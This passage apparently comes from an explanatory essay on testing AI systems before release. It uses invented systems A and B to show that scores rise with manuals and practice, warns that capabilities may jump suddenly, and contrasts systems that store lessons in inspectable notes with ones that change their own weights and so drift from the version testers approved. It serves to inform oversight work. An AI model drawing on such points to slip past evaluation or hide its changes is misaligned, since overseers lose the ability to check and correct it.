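If testers gave the invented system B the manual and watched one game, they would record a score of 30, but a user who let B play twenty games could see it score 80. If they tested A, the other invented system, without a manual, they would record 20, but a user could raise that to 70 by supplying the right text. A test before release therefore has to cover what a system could learn from the texts and practice that users might give it.

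Testers can supply good manuals and expert advice and allow plenty of practice, but they have only weeks, while users may have years. Testers could extrapolate the learning curve beyond the test period, but a dangerous ability might appear in a sudden jump that a smooth curve would not predict, like those on single tasks in EdgeBench.

Where a system keeps what it learns also affects how easily people can oversee it. If its weights are fixed, the lessons are in notes and other files, which the developer can inspect, limit or delete to return the system to the state that testers examined. But copies of the system can share notes, so a lesson that one copy learns may soon reach all of them. A system that changes its own weights is harder to oversee, because the version in use is no longer the one that testers approved, and nobody can simply read what has changed. It would need periodic retesting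 for as long as people use it.
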